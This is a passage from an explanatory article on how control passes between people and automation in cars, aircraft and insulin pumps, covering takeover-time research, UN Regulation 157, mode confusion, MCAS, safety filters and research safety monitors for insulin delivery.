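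When the lorry turns off, the driver switches cruise control back on. The controller commands 0.2·5 + 0.01·150 = 2.5 m/s². Of this, 1 m/s² is due to the present error and 1.5 m/s² to the error accumulated during the half minute when the driver was in control. S can shrink only while the car is above its target speed, so the car accelerates past 30 m/s and reaches 35.7 m/s, or 129 km/h.

Bumpless transfer prevents the jump by choosing S so that the first automatic command matches what the car is already doing. The driver was holding a steady speed, so the first command should be 0:

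S = (0 − 0.2·5)/0.01 = −100 m

The car then speeds up smoothly and approaches 30 m/s without passing it.

| What happens to S | First command (m/s²) | Highest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps growing while the driver is in control | 2.5 | 35.7 |
| The controller resets it to 0 | 1.0 | 30.7 |
| The controller sets it to −100 m | 0 | 30.0 |

These figures ignore air resistance and assume that the engine can deliver the acceleration. Bumpless transfer also has a drawback, since the car takes about 17 seconds to make up half the difference in speed. A driver who wants to speed up faster can press the accelerator.

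A system can also hand control to a person gradually. Regulation 157 lets a car continue some corrective steering after deactivation and reduce it bit by bit, so that the driver gets used to steering again.

An insulin controller needs an accurate record of doses as well as a sensible value for its accumulated error. If the example patient unplugs the pump for an hour's swim without suspending it, the pump might release 2 units into the air. The controller would count those units as insulin on board and later give too little insulin, a shortfall corresponding to 90 mg/dL. If it also added up the error from the rising glucose, that would push it toward giving too much. The two mistakes could cancel, but not reliably. Suspending the pump first at least keeps the dose record correct.

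### How long drivers take to respond

In a requested handover, the time budget runs from the request to the point where the automatic system can't continue. The takeover time is how much of that budget the driver uses before acting. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input.

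*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest quantitative summary, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, in which the example car travels 82 m.

Much of the range comes from how urgent the situation was. The average was 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most eight seconds away or the experimenters had told people to react as fast as possible, and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Other comparisons, made within the same experiments, show what slows drivers down:

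- Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds, or 40 m for the example car.
- Having their eyes closed before the request added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested this.
- Drivers were 1.00 second faster the second time they took over.
- A sound made drivers 1.41 seconds faster than a visual signal alone, and so did a vibration, though again few studies tested either.

Because drivers improve with practice, experiments with repeated takeovers probably overestimate how well people take over in ordinary driving. A driver whose car issues its first takeover request after six months is more like the inexperienced participants.

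Drivers also take longer to resume control when they are given more time to do so. The table combines averages from a review by Eriksson and Stanton with results from an experiment by Politis and colleagues that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, both as reported by Zhang and colleagues.

| Time budget (s) | Average takeover time (s) | Distance at 30 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 | 34 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 62 |
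| 6 | 2.69 | 81 |
| 7 | 3.04 | 91 |
| 60 | 19.8 | 594 |

The rows come from different experiments, but Zhang and colleagues found the same effect within experiments, where a longer budget added 1.35 seconds on average. A takeover time therefore depends on both how fast drivers can respond and how fast they think they need to. The 19.8-second takeover time may be longer than drivers need, because nothing in the countdown required them to hurry. A takeover in 1.14 seconds doesn't show that three seconds is enough, because a driver who grabs the wheel in time may still not understand the traffic.

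An average also gives little information about the slowest drivers. In the countdown experiment, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds, so a driver one standard deviation slower than average took 29 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times usually had a wider spread too. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in the distribution, so a designer who plans for the average driver overlooks the cases that lead to collisions.

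Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People in a simulator know that a crash won't hurt them, which could make them slower to take over, but they also know that the experimenter will probably test them soon, which could make them faster.

### How well they drive afterwards

Takeover time ends with the driver's first input, but the driver still has to brake or steer correctly. The review *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* finds that more factors affect the quality of control after a takeover than affect takeover time. Time budget, practice, failures without a warning and handheld devices affect both. The review lists trust, fatigue and alcohol only as influences on the quality of control. A tired driver might therefore brake on time and then steer badly, and a test that measured only response time would not detect the poor steering.

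Longer time budgets seem to help. Zhang and colleagues cite a review of 11 studies in which Radlmayr and Bengler linked longer budgets to slower but better takeovers. They judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. In another review, Walch and colleagues found ten seconds adequate but noted that the driver's condition and the situation also matter.

Two recent simulator studies assess more than how quickly drivers take over. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) measured several reaction times and asked drivers whether they had enough time, how risky the takeover felt and how satisfied they were with their performance. Drivers who knew more about the traffic situation looked back at the road and pressed the mode switch sooner. Takeover time depended mainly on drivers' spare mental capacity.

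This distinction is useful because a car can measure where someone is looking more easily than how occupied their mind is. A driver on a difficult phone call could look up at once and still be slow to act.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) used a simulator at Delft University of Technology to study time budgets that adapt to the driver. Participants travelled at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while doing an n-back task, in which they compared each item in a sequence with one from a few steps earlier. The request to take over came seven seconds, or about 194 m, before a collision site.

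The experimenters varied the start of the request between 30 and 60 seconds after automatic driving began, so that participants couldn't predict it. They also told participants to drop the task immediately. This is a well-controlled test of drivers who have been away from the road for less than a minute and intend to respond at once, but it's a poor guide to someone who has been watching a film for half an hour and wants to keep watching.

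### The ten-second rule

Regulation 157 originally limited automated lane-keeping systems to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. The driver may stop supervising but must remain available. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must request a takeover. It must also warn a driver who seems unavailable, for example because their eyes are closed, and request a takeover if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

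Suppose the example car has such a system and requests a takeover at 30 m/s.

| Time after the request | Distance travelled | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | A visual signal and a sound or vibration; the car's own displays stop showing films or other entertainment |
| 4 s | 120 m | By now, the car must have escalated the warning and added a vibration or similar signal |
| 10 s | 300 m | The earliest moment at which the car may normally begin a safe stop |
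| 17.5 s | 412 m | The car is stationary, if it brakes at 4 m/s² |

The regulation calls the safe stop a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The car should brake no harder than 4 m/s² and switches its hazard lights on. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver can't use the system again until the next engine start.

The rule stops entertainment on the car's built-in screens but not on a phone in the driver's hand. In the experiments, a handheld device was one of the things that most slowed drivers in taking back control.

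For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. If the car travels at a constant 30 m/s until it starts braking, the request must come at least 412 m before the event.

A ten-second request is too slow for an obstacle that the car has only just detected. At the example car's speed, the sensors must detect obstacles at least 106 m ahead, which is about 3.5 seconds of driving. Braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 90 m to stop, which leaves half a second to start braking. The United Nations regulation therefore makes the car responsible for avoiding such collisions, with an emergency manoeuvre if necessary. The ten-second request is for problems that let the car keep driving for a while, such as worsening weather or a failed sensor with a backup.

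Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in the experiments. It is about half the average in the countdown experiment, but those drivers would presumably have responded sooner to an escalating alarm. Ten seconds is a reasonable minimum, and the safe stop protects drivers who need longer.

The main change in 2026 came on 24 June, when the United Nations forum that sets vehicle rules adopted a separate regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The new regulation requires manufacturers to make a safety case for the whole system.

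A companion amendment to Regulation 157, which was due for a vote in the same month, would exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). Those cars would no longer be subject to the ten-second minimum in Regulation 157. In September, a working group approved two further amendments for a vote in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs says they deal with safety management and with approval for use in several countries, so they do not change the transition times.

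### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person acts on a wrong belief about which mode the system is in. It is most likely when a system switches off only partly. A car that controls its own steering and speed has two values of m, one for each. If automatic steering switches off (m = 0) while automatic speed control stays on (m = 1), the car continues at 30 m/s and may feel much as it did a moment earlier.

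The best-documented case comes from the investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot combined a steering function, Autosteer, with cruise control that adjusted to traffic. If a driver applied enough torque to the wheel, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) attributes 111 crashes to this kind of override, which drivers appeared to make by accident or without realising what it did. In 43 of the 55 crashes it analyses in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override, usually by running off the road. None of the 111 crashes was fatal, and the 55 caused one recorded injury.

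NHTSA inferred drivers' beliefs from vehicle data, so it can't be certain that every driver was confused. It considers driver inattention, combined with the system's design, the main cause. When a driver steered, the other partly automated cars it tested paused lane-centring and then resumed it automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's pull and then switched its steering off, which NHTSA says can discourage drivers from steering at all.

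NHTSA notes that Tesla's recall was partly meant to reduce mode confusion.

One solution is to resume steering automatically, so that the driver gets back the mode they believe they are in. For cars that drive without supervision, Regulation 157 instead prohibits an automatic fallback to any other function that continuously steers or controls speed. When the system switches off, the driver has to do both. Emergency braking and stability control remain on. Either rule is safer than leaving part of the automation running without the driver's knowledge.

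Insulin pumps also leave automatic mode, sometimes without the user choosing it. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart* compares two insulins in users of the MiniMed 670G, an older hybrid system, and lists the reasons for 1,194 exits.

| Reason for leaving automatic mode | Share of exits |
|---|---|
| Glucose above 300 mg/dL for an hour, or above 250 mg/dL for three hours | 30% |
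| Controller at its maximum or minimum rate for too long | 28% |
| User switched automatic mode off or suspended the pump | 15% |
| Not identified | 27% |

The limits in the second row were four hours at the maximum rate and two and a half at the minimum, each followed by an hour and a half at a fixed "safe basal" rate. Such limits are sensible because glucose that stays high after hours of maximum delivery may point to a blocked infusion set. But they also meant that more than half of the exits gave control to users when the algorithm was having difficulty controlling glucose, which is when manual dosing is hardest. Bainbridge described the same problem in control rooms.

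Exits from automatic mode were frequent on early systems. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, children and adolescents had 8.4 exits a week in the first two weeks and 4.2 in the third month. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, a trial of a newer algorithm in adolescents and adults, reports 1.2 a week. The most common causes in that trial were users turning automatic mode off, missed sensor calibrations and expired sensors. The groups differed in age and experience, so the newer algorithm may not explain the whole improvement.

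About a quarter of the exits in that trial happened overnight, when a user may sleep through the alarm. On average, each person had an overnight exit roughly one night in 23.

Returning to automatic mode can also take a long time. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* covers 4,120 users, who had 0.9 exits a week and spent 94.1% of the time in automatic mode. The remaining 5.9% is about ten hours a week, or about 11 hours per exit. A few users who left automatic mode off for weeks could account for much of this, so the typical exit may be far shorter.

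### When an override does harm

An override is useful if it prevents more harm than it causes, which depends on how good the controller is. Suppose a driver corrects 90% of a car's dangerous errors but intervenes needlessly once every 100 hours, and one needless intervention in 1,000 causes a crash. Over 100,000 hours, the needless interventions cause one crash on average.

If the car makes a dangerous error every 10,000 hours, the driver prevents nine crashes for every one they cause, so the override is worth having. If the car makes one every 200,000 hours, the driver prevents only 0.45 crashes for every one they cause, so the override causes more crashes than it prevents.

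These rates are invented, and the real ones are hard to find because crash records leave out the accidents that a good override prevented. NHTSA's Tesla investigation includes 111 crashes after an apparently accidental override and 211 in which the car hit something in front of it. In the 135 crashes where investigators could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In 109 crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds. Drivers could override the system in all of these cars, but that didn't help those who hadn't noticed the danger.

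The crash counts suggest that making an override easier to trigger isn't automatically safer. They don't show that accidental overrides, with 111 crashes, are half as dangerous as missed ones, with 211, because the crashes differed in severity. All 13 deadly crashes in these two groups were frontal.

A needless override of a pump is usually less dangerous if it withholds insulin than if it adds some. Suppose the example patient sees a reading of 85 mg/dL and suspends the pump, although the controller has already stopped the basal supply and would have resumed it an hour later. If the patient restarts the pump two hours after the controller would have, the suspension has withheld 2 units, and glucose ends up about 90 mg/dL higher than it would have been. A needless 2-unit injection would lower glucose by the same amount, which from 85 mg/dL would be a medical emergency.

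When the sensor reads too high, the patient is the only protection against low blood glucose, and someone who feels the symptoms has good reason to suspend the pump before doing a finger-prick test.

Switching automatic control off for long periods can lead to more episodes of low glucose. *Hypoglycaemia incidence and recovery during home use of hybrid closed‐loop insulin delivery* counted 377 episodes in adults with type 1 diabetes during automatic control and 662 during ordinary pump therapy. Even so, in *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, the share of time spent in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 63% after six months, and ten of the 71 children who started on the system eventually stopped using it.

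## Limits on human commands and proof of safety

Many systems limit what a person can command because a mistaken override can do more harm than good. These limits also stop some slips, such as a misplaced decimal point. But they can block a person who is right, and they are only as reliable as the measurements and assumptions behind them.

### Dose limits, suspension and emergency braking

An insulin pump has a maximum bolus, which the patient or a clinician sets beforehand. If the example patient's maximum is 10 units, the pump won't deliver 60 units when the patient meant to enter 6.0. But a fixed maximum has to allow the largest dose the patient might need, so the pump will still deliver 9 units if the patient enters that for a meal that needs 6.

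Suspension on a predicted low depends on the state of the plant. A pump might extend the trend of the latest readings 30 minutes ahead and withhold basal insulin if the result is below 70 mg/dL. If glucose is 110 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, the forecast is 80 and delivery continues. At 95 mg/dL with the same trend, the forecast is 65, and the pump stops delivering the basal rate that the patient programmed. A false alarm does little harm, since an hour without basal insulin raises the example patient's glucose by about 45 mg/dL.

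Automatic emergency braking adds a command instead of withholding one, so a false alarm is more dangerous. Braking hard on a clear motorway can cause a rear-end collision. Designers therefore tend to let the system act only when a collision is nearly certain, which may leave too little room to stop.

Suppose the example car is travelling at 20 m/s on a damp road, where it can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 20²/(2·6) = 33 m to stop. If emergency braking starts 30 m from a stationary car, the example car hits it at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). Braking a sixth of a second earlier would avoid the crash.

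### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), pairs a complex controller, which performs well but cannot be completely verified, with one simple enough to verify. A decision module leaves the complex controller in charge as long as the simple one could still keep the plant safe, and switches to the simple one before that stops being true.

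The complex controller can also be a person. For the car at 20 m/s, the simple controller might only brake at 6 m/s², which stops the car in about 33 m. If the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, the car covers another 2 m before the next check. If the driver is accelerating at 3 m/s², the stopping distance also grows by 1 m in that time. The module therefore has to switch to braking when the obstacle is about 36 m away.

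Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, describe a similar design that they call a last-resort safety filter. It gives the driver complete freedom until the last moment when the car can still avoid a failure, then takes over completely. They argue that such abrupt takeovers can surprise and confuse drivers and reduce their sense of control.

### The closest permitted command

A safety filter can instead change the person's command gradually. At each moment it solves a small optimisation problem:

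choose u to minimise (u − h)², among the permitted values of u

If the person's command h is permitted, the filter leaves it unchanged, so u = h. Otherwise, the filter picks the permitted command closest to h.

For the car approaching a stationary obstacle, h is the acceleration the driver requests. To decide what to permit, the filter calculates a safety margin M, which is the gap D to the obstacle minus the stopping distance at speed v:

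M = D − v²/12

The car can still stop in time as long as M is zero or more. A common rule, known as a control barrier function, lets the margin shrink more slowly the smaller it gets:

dM/dt ≥ −γ·M

The constant γ sets how late the filter intervenes. As the car moves, the gap shrinks at v, and accelerating at u increases the stopping distance at a rate of v·u/6. If γ is 1 per second, the rule becomes

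u ≤ 6·(M/v − 1)

Suppose the driver hasn't seen the obstacle and requests a gentle acceleration of 1 m/s². The table compares the smooth filter with a last-resort filter at each distance from the obstacle, for a car travelling at 20 m/s.

| Gap (m) | Margin M (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Smooth filter's command (m/s²) | Last-resort filter's command (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 27 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
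| 53 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 43 | 10 | −3 | −3 | 1 |
| 33 | 0 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

In practice, the smooth filter would have slowed the car before it got within 43 m. If the driver were already braking at 4 m/s² at that distance, the filter would not interfere. Full braking satisfies the rule whenever M is zero or more, so the filter always has at least one allowed command.

A smoother intervention has to start earlier. If γ were 2 instead of 1, the driver could hold 20 m/s until the gap was 43 m, but the braking would then be harder. Oh and colleagues add that a smooth filter generally protects a smaller set of states than the largest set from which the car could stay safe.

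A study with 83 people tested the smooth filter in Assetto Corsa, a realistic car-racing simulator. The filter improved safety and satisfaction compared with no assistance, without reducing drivers' comfort or sense of control. Compared with a conventional filter, it improved comfort, satisfaction and the sense of control, and was at least as robust. This is good evidence that people accept small corrections more readily than sudden ones, at least in a simulator.

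The filter in that experiment used a neural network to estimate the margin, because nobody had written down equations for the simulated car. Even with exact equations, a filter needs accurate figures. If the road is wetter than those figures imply, a last-resort filter starts braking too late, as the automatic system did when the car was towing a trailer.

Filters also help with shared control, where averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) places the filter after the blending step, so it checks the average before a robot carries it out. This would stop the example car from driving straight into the crate, but choosing the closest safe command wouldn't determine which way to steer, because passing on the left and passing on the right are equally far from a straight course. The same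 paper mentions filters that limit contact forces in robotic surgery, which serve a similar purpose to the force boundaries a surgeon feels.

### Who has the last word

Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about whether pilots should be able to override a filter on their commands. In normal operation, flight-envelope protection on Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft prevents the pilot from exceeding certain limits, such as a load of 2.5 g or a bank of 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the stick. On the Boeing 777, the controls resist when the aircraft nears a stall or banks too steeply, but the pilot can overcome the resistance.

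Supporters of hard limits argue that they let a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain pull the stick fully back without judging how close the aircraft is to stalling. People who favour pilot authority argue that designers can't foresee every emergency, and they often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered with a pull of about 5 g, twice the load the aircraft was designed for, and landed it badly damaged. Nobody knows whether a gentler pull would also have worked, which weakens the example.

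Hard limits also depend on sensors. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at nearly the same wrong value. (The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and a wing stalls if that angle is too steep.) The computers rejected the third sensor's correct reading and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft wasn't stalling. It lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent.

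MCAS, a program on the Boeing 737 MAX, had less protection against a bad sensor. It tilted the horizontal tail to lower the nose when the angle of attack seemed too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered MCAS on two flights soon after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

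Envelope protection normally intervenes only when a pilot's command would take the aircraft past a limit. MCAS, by contrast, repeatedly issued its own commands. On the first flight, the pilots used the switches on the control column to raise the nose more than 20 times, and MCAS kept lowering it.

In principle, the pilots could override MCAS with two other switches, which cut power to the motor that moved the tail. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the first crew had to work out what was happening while several warnings sounded. The second crew cut the power but apparently couldn't move the tail by hand at the speed they were flying. When power returned to the motor, MCAS lowered the nose again. An off switch therefore gives a person authority only if they know when to use it and can control the plant afterwards. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to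 act only once for each event and never to command more than the pilots can counter with the control column.

In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) attribute the repeated interventions to a fixed division of authority combined with faulty sensor data. They propose a filter that limits the automation and leaves the pilot's command unchanged. Among the automation commands that keep the pilot's workload within bounds, the filter selects the one closest to what the automation proposed. It always permits an automation command of zero.

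Some earlier systems also adjust the automation to the pilot's workload, but faulty automation can change the workload and so distort the measurement used to limit the automation. Uzun and Yildiz avoid this by running a model of how the same pilot would fly without help. The filter takes its workload bounds from the model and keeps the real aircraft close to the modelled one. In simulations of a pilot controlling the pitch of an F-16 fighter, the bounds held under four kinds of severely faulty assistance.

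The method assumes that a well-trained pilot can keep the aircraft stable without the automation, so switching it off is always safe. Switching off the automation is not always safe for the example patient, who may be asleep.

Most cars let the driver override the automation. United Nations Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in cars, requires that the driver be able to interrupt the braking, for example by pressing the accelerator to the floor. However, a lane-keeping system under Regulation 157 may suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. An insulin pump user can always bypass the controller by eating or by injecting insulin with a pen, which no pump can prevent.

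The central question in the dispute is whether people misjudge the situation more often than sensors misread it, and accident records alone are not enough to answer it. The cases still support limiting both the person and the machine. Overriding a safety limit should require a deliberate action, and a single faulty sensor should never give the machine more authority than the person can counter.

### Why human input makes proof harder

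To prove that a fully automated system is safe, an engineer has to show that it stays safe under every disturbance considered. In a hybrid loop, the proof must also cover what the person does:

x(t) stays in S for every h in H, every p in P and every e in E

S is the set of safe states, H contains the human commands considered, P contains the disturbances people cause, and E contains all other disturbances. If the person can switch automatic control on and off, the proof must also cover every possible switching sequence. The engineer has to choose H and P, and this choice largely determines how useful the proof is.

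Suppose the example patient's glucose is 110 mg/dL, and the patient announces a 60 g meal. A filter permits only doses that leave glucose at 70 mg/dL or more after the food and insulin have finished acting. The largest permitted dose depends on how much of the meal the proof assumes the patient will eat.

| Carbohydrate the proof assumes | Largest permitted dose (units) |
|---|---|
| All 60 g | 6.9 |
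| At least 48 g | 5.7 |
| At least 30 g | 3.9 |
| Possibly none | 0.9 |

(The table leaves out what happens before the final value and any rescue by withholding basal insulin or eating more.)

The limit in the last row is safe whatever the patient eats, but it makes the bolus almost useless. If the patient eats the whole meal, the controller has to deliver the other 5.1 units after glucose starts to rise. The first row allows the full 6 units, but the proof doesn't cover a patient who takes that bolus and eats only 20 g.

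Driving has the same problem. A pedestrian on the kerb could step out at any moment, and if the proof allows for this, the car has to crawl past everyone on the pavement. Oh and colleagues note that early work on safe interaction guarded against the worst possible human decisions, which could make robots overly cautious. Uber's test car was not cautious enough, because its system made no allowance for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

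Some newer filters adjust their assumptions as predictions of what a person will do become more or less certain. This reduces needless caution, but the safety guarantee then depends on how good those predictions are.

People also respond to the limits. A patient who wants more than the permitted 6.9 units can announce 90 g instead of 60 g, which raises the limit to 9.9 units. A set of inputs engineers collected before adding the filter may therefore not describe how people behave afterwards.

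### A monitor that allows for uncertainty

If no set of human inputs is quite right, a system can predict a range of outcomes and base its actions on the worst one. In *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024) built a monitor of this kind, called STL-U (signal temporal logic with uncertainty), and tested it on insulin delivery and driving. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about how a quantity changes over time, such as "glucose always stays above 70 mg/dL".

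The monitor starts with a neural network that predicts glucose over the next 30 minutes from the past 30 minutes of sensor readings, meals, insulin doses and related data. The system makes the prediction 30 times, randomly dropping some of the network's connections each time. A wide spread in the predictions indicates high uncertainty. The monitor uses this spread to calculate a 95% confidence range for glucose at each future moment.

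The monitor then measures how far each range is from breaking the rule, which gives a robustness interval from the worst case to the best. In an example from the paper, the predicted range at one moment is 60 to 80 mg/dL, so the distance from the limit of 70 is between −10 and +10. Later the range is 40 to 65, which gives −30 to −5. The rule has to hold at every moment, so the monitor takes the lowest worst case and the lowest best case, which gives an overall interval of −30 to −5.

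If both ends of the interval are above zero, every prediction in the range satisfies the rule. If the interval includes zero, only some do. Here both ends are below zero, so the monitor predicts a low even in the best case.

The controller changes the basal rate according to the worst case. If it doesn't predict a low, it checks a second rule, that glucose stays below 180 mg/dL.

| Worst case predicted | Basal rate | Example patient (units an hour) |
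|---|---|---|
| Below 50 mg/dL | Stopped | 0 |
| 50 to 70 mg/dL | 80% of normal | 0.8 |
| Neither low nor high | Normal | 1 |
| 180 to 250 mg/dL | 120% of normal | 1.2 |
| Above 250 mg/dL | 150% of normal | 1.5 |

In the paper's example, the worst case is 40 mg/dL, so the basal supply stops. The controller can also give a meal bolus up to 45 minutes before a planned meal, but not while glucose is low or the controller predicts a low.

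Choosing the width of the range involves the same trade-off as choosing H and P. A wide range is more likely to contain the true value but causes more false alarms. Dong and colleagues chose the network's settings based on both how close its predictions came to the true values and whether they correctly showed if the safety rule was met. For virtual adults, choosing the settings by prediction accuracy alone gave a combined score for false alarms and misses of 0.66, where 1 is perfect. Using both criteria raised the score to 0.93.

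They tested the monitor and controller over seven simulated days on 30 virtual patients.

| Virtual patients | Time in range, ordinary controller | Time in range, with STL-U | Time below 70 mg/dL, ordinary controller | Time below 70 mg/dL, with STL-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 adults | 90.9% | 96.3% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 10 adolescents | 80.9% | 85.2% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| 10 children | 63.6% | 74.8% | 29.4% | 19.3% |

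Time in range rose significantly in all three groups, but the fall in the number of separate highs and lows was significant only for adults. In another test, the monitor warned of trouble in adults 23 minutes ahead on average, compared with about one minute for a monitor that used only the average prediction. For adolescents, the earlier warnings were slightly less accurate.

The comparison favors the method because the ordinary controller delivers basal insulin at a constant rate, whereas commercial hybrid systems adjust it every few minutes. The results therefore don't show that STL-U would improve on commercial systems. The virtual children also still had low glucose for more than four and a half hours a day, which clinics would not accept.

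In the driving test, a simulated car followed another along a straight road at an average of about 16 km/h. Acceleration and braking had to stay below 6 m/s². With a cautious driver model, the average number of violations fell from 4.9 to 0.5, and the average following distance grew from 14.5 m to 20.0 m. With an aggressive model, violations fell from 4.2 to 0.5, and the distance grew from 12.6 m to 20.3 m.

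Both drivers were computer programs, and a violation meant harsh acceleration or braking, not a crash. The rule would also be dangerous as a general limit, because a driver should brake as hard as possible when needed to avoid a pedestrian.

Dong and colleagues prove that the monitor correctly calculates whether a predicted glucose range satisfies a rule. They don't prove that a real patient's glucose will stay within that range, for example after an injection the pump has no record of.

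### GlucOS and KnowSafe

Two other research systems for insulin delivery deal with a controller that might be wrong or under attack. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Simplex idea. A neural network proposes doses, and a simple controller uses the sensor readings and insulin on board to calculate what it would have delivered. The network may deliver at most three hours' worth of basal insulin more than the simple controller would have, and GlucOS reduces the network's doses to stay within that limit.

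For the example patient, this limit is 3 units. If the network mistakenly delivers that dose at 110 mg/dL and the pump then withholds basal insulin, the surplus is gone after three hours. Before then, however, glucose falls to about 49 mg/dL under the assumptions of the earlier meal calculations. The limit reduces a potentially fatal error to a low that the patient can treat with food. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction can still cause a low and describe the user as the last line of defence.

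GlucOS also checks whether the body responds as expected. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than calculated, the pump stops delivering insulin. If this continues for two hours, GlucOS alerts the user and switches to manual mode. Like the MiniMed 670G, it can therefore hand control to the user when manual dosing is hardest.

The researchers used mathematical proof to check the most important functions and found nine bugs. All nine were outside the core dosing algorithms, in parts that seemed less critical, such as user settings, but affected the algorithms in unexpected ways. This supports the view that human inputs most need proof. The researchers also tested each function, but they translated the code by hand between the proof language and the app's language, so translation errors are still possible.

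*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) protects against faults and attacks that alter a controller's inputs or outputs. One network predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and another two hours ahead. If either predicts a value outside 70 to 180 mg/dL, KnowSafe plans a gradual path back to the target and calculates the doses needed to follow it. The user can choose between automatic correction and a suggested plan to carry out by hand. The same group had earlier built a monitor that checked each pump command against rules for the patient's current state, described in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021). It prevented 54% of hazards in simulation.

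| | GlucOS | KnowSafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated patients** | 21 | 20 |
| **Simulated fault** | Doses ten times too large | Altered glucose readings or insulin rates inside the controller |
| **Simulated result** | 78% time in range, against 0% without the limit | 92.8% of hazards prevented, against 50.9% with fixed rules |
| **Use by people for dosing** | One person | None |
| **Other human evidence** | Six people used its alerts | Recorded patient data, to test glucose predictions only |

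The two simulated results measure different things, so they don't show which system is safer. When the network's doses were right, limiting it in GlucOS reduced time in range only slightly, from 93.5% to 92.9% among virtual adults and from 85.2% to 82.4% among adolescents.

KnowSafe's simulations each lasted 12.5 hours and included no meals or exercise, the human disturbances that make a hybrid loop hard to control. In the 6,545 runs that would otherwise have become hazardous, glucose still left the safe range in 472, mostly by going too high, but never fell below 54 mg/dL. KnowSafe intervened needlessly in 5.4% of the 11,095 harmless runs but caused no new hazards. When an attacker also altered the sensor readings, the share of hazards it prevented fell from 92.8% to 88.7%.

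Only one person used GlucOS for dosing, starting in November 2023. In one week with the neural network, time in range was 97.2%, compared with 96.3% under the simple controller. The limits replaced the network's commands with the simple controller's 27% of the time. Over a separate 90 days, glucose fell faster than the allowed margin 9% of the time, but never for more than 65 minutes at a stretch. The researchers reviewed one week of this data with the user and found that exercise had caused all five of the longer episodes. These results show only that the system can work for one experienced user.

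The other six people kept their usual treatment and received an alert when GlucOS predicted low glucose within 15 minutes. Over two months, their average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. There was no control group, so the drop may have come from people being more careful because they were in a study. Five of the six customized their alert settings.

Good results in simulation may not carry over to real life. *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ren and Kouzel, 2022) compares its simulations with a six-month trial of 168 people. Two simulated controllers kept glucose in range 93.5% and 79.5% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the people in the trial. The simulated controllers may have been better, but virtual patients also don't forget boluses or sleep through alarms, as real people sometimes do.

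### Medical standards and the EU AI Act

Regulators don't require proof that a medical controller is safe for every possible human input. IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing controllers that regulate something in the body, requires manufacturers to analyse how the body responds, plan for disturbances, define what the device does when automatic control fails, and test the whole loop.

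The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers similar topics but makes recommendations instead of binding rules. It also warns that users may become complacent, lose track of what the controller is doing or lose the skill to take over. Simulation can supply part of the evidence. Dong and colleagues used a simulator that the FDA has accepted as a substitute for some testing before human trials.

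Human-factors validation tests whether people can use the finished device safely. Under the FDA's 2016 human-factors guidance, at least 15 representative users from each distinct user group carry out the critical tasks in realistic conditions. The manufacturer then has to investigate every error that could cause serious harm.

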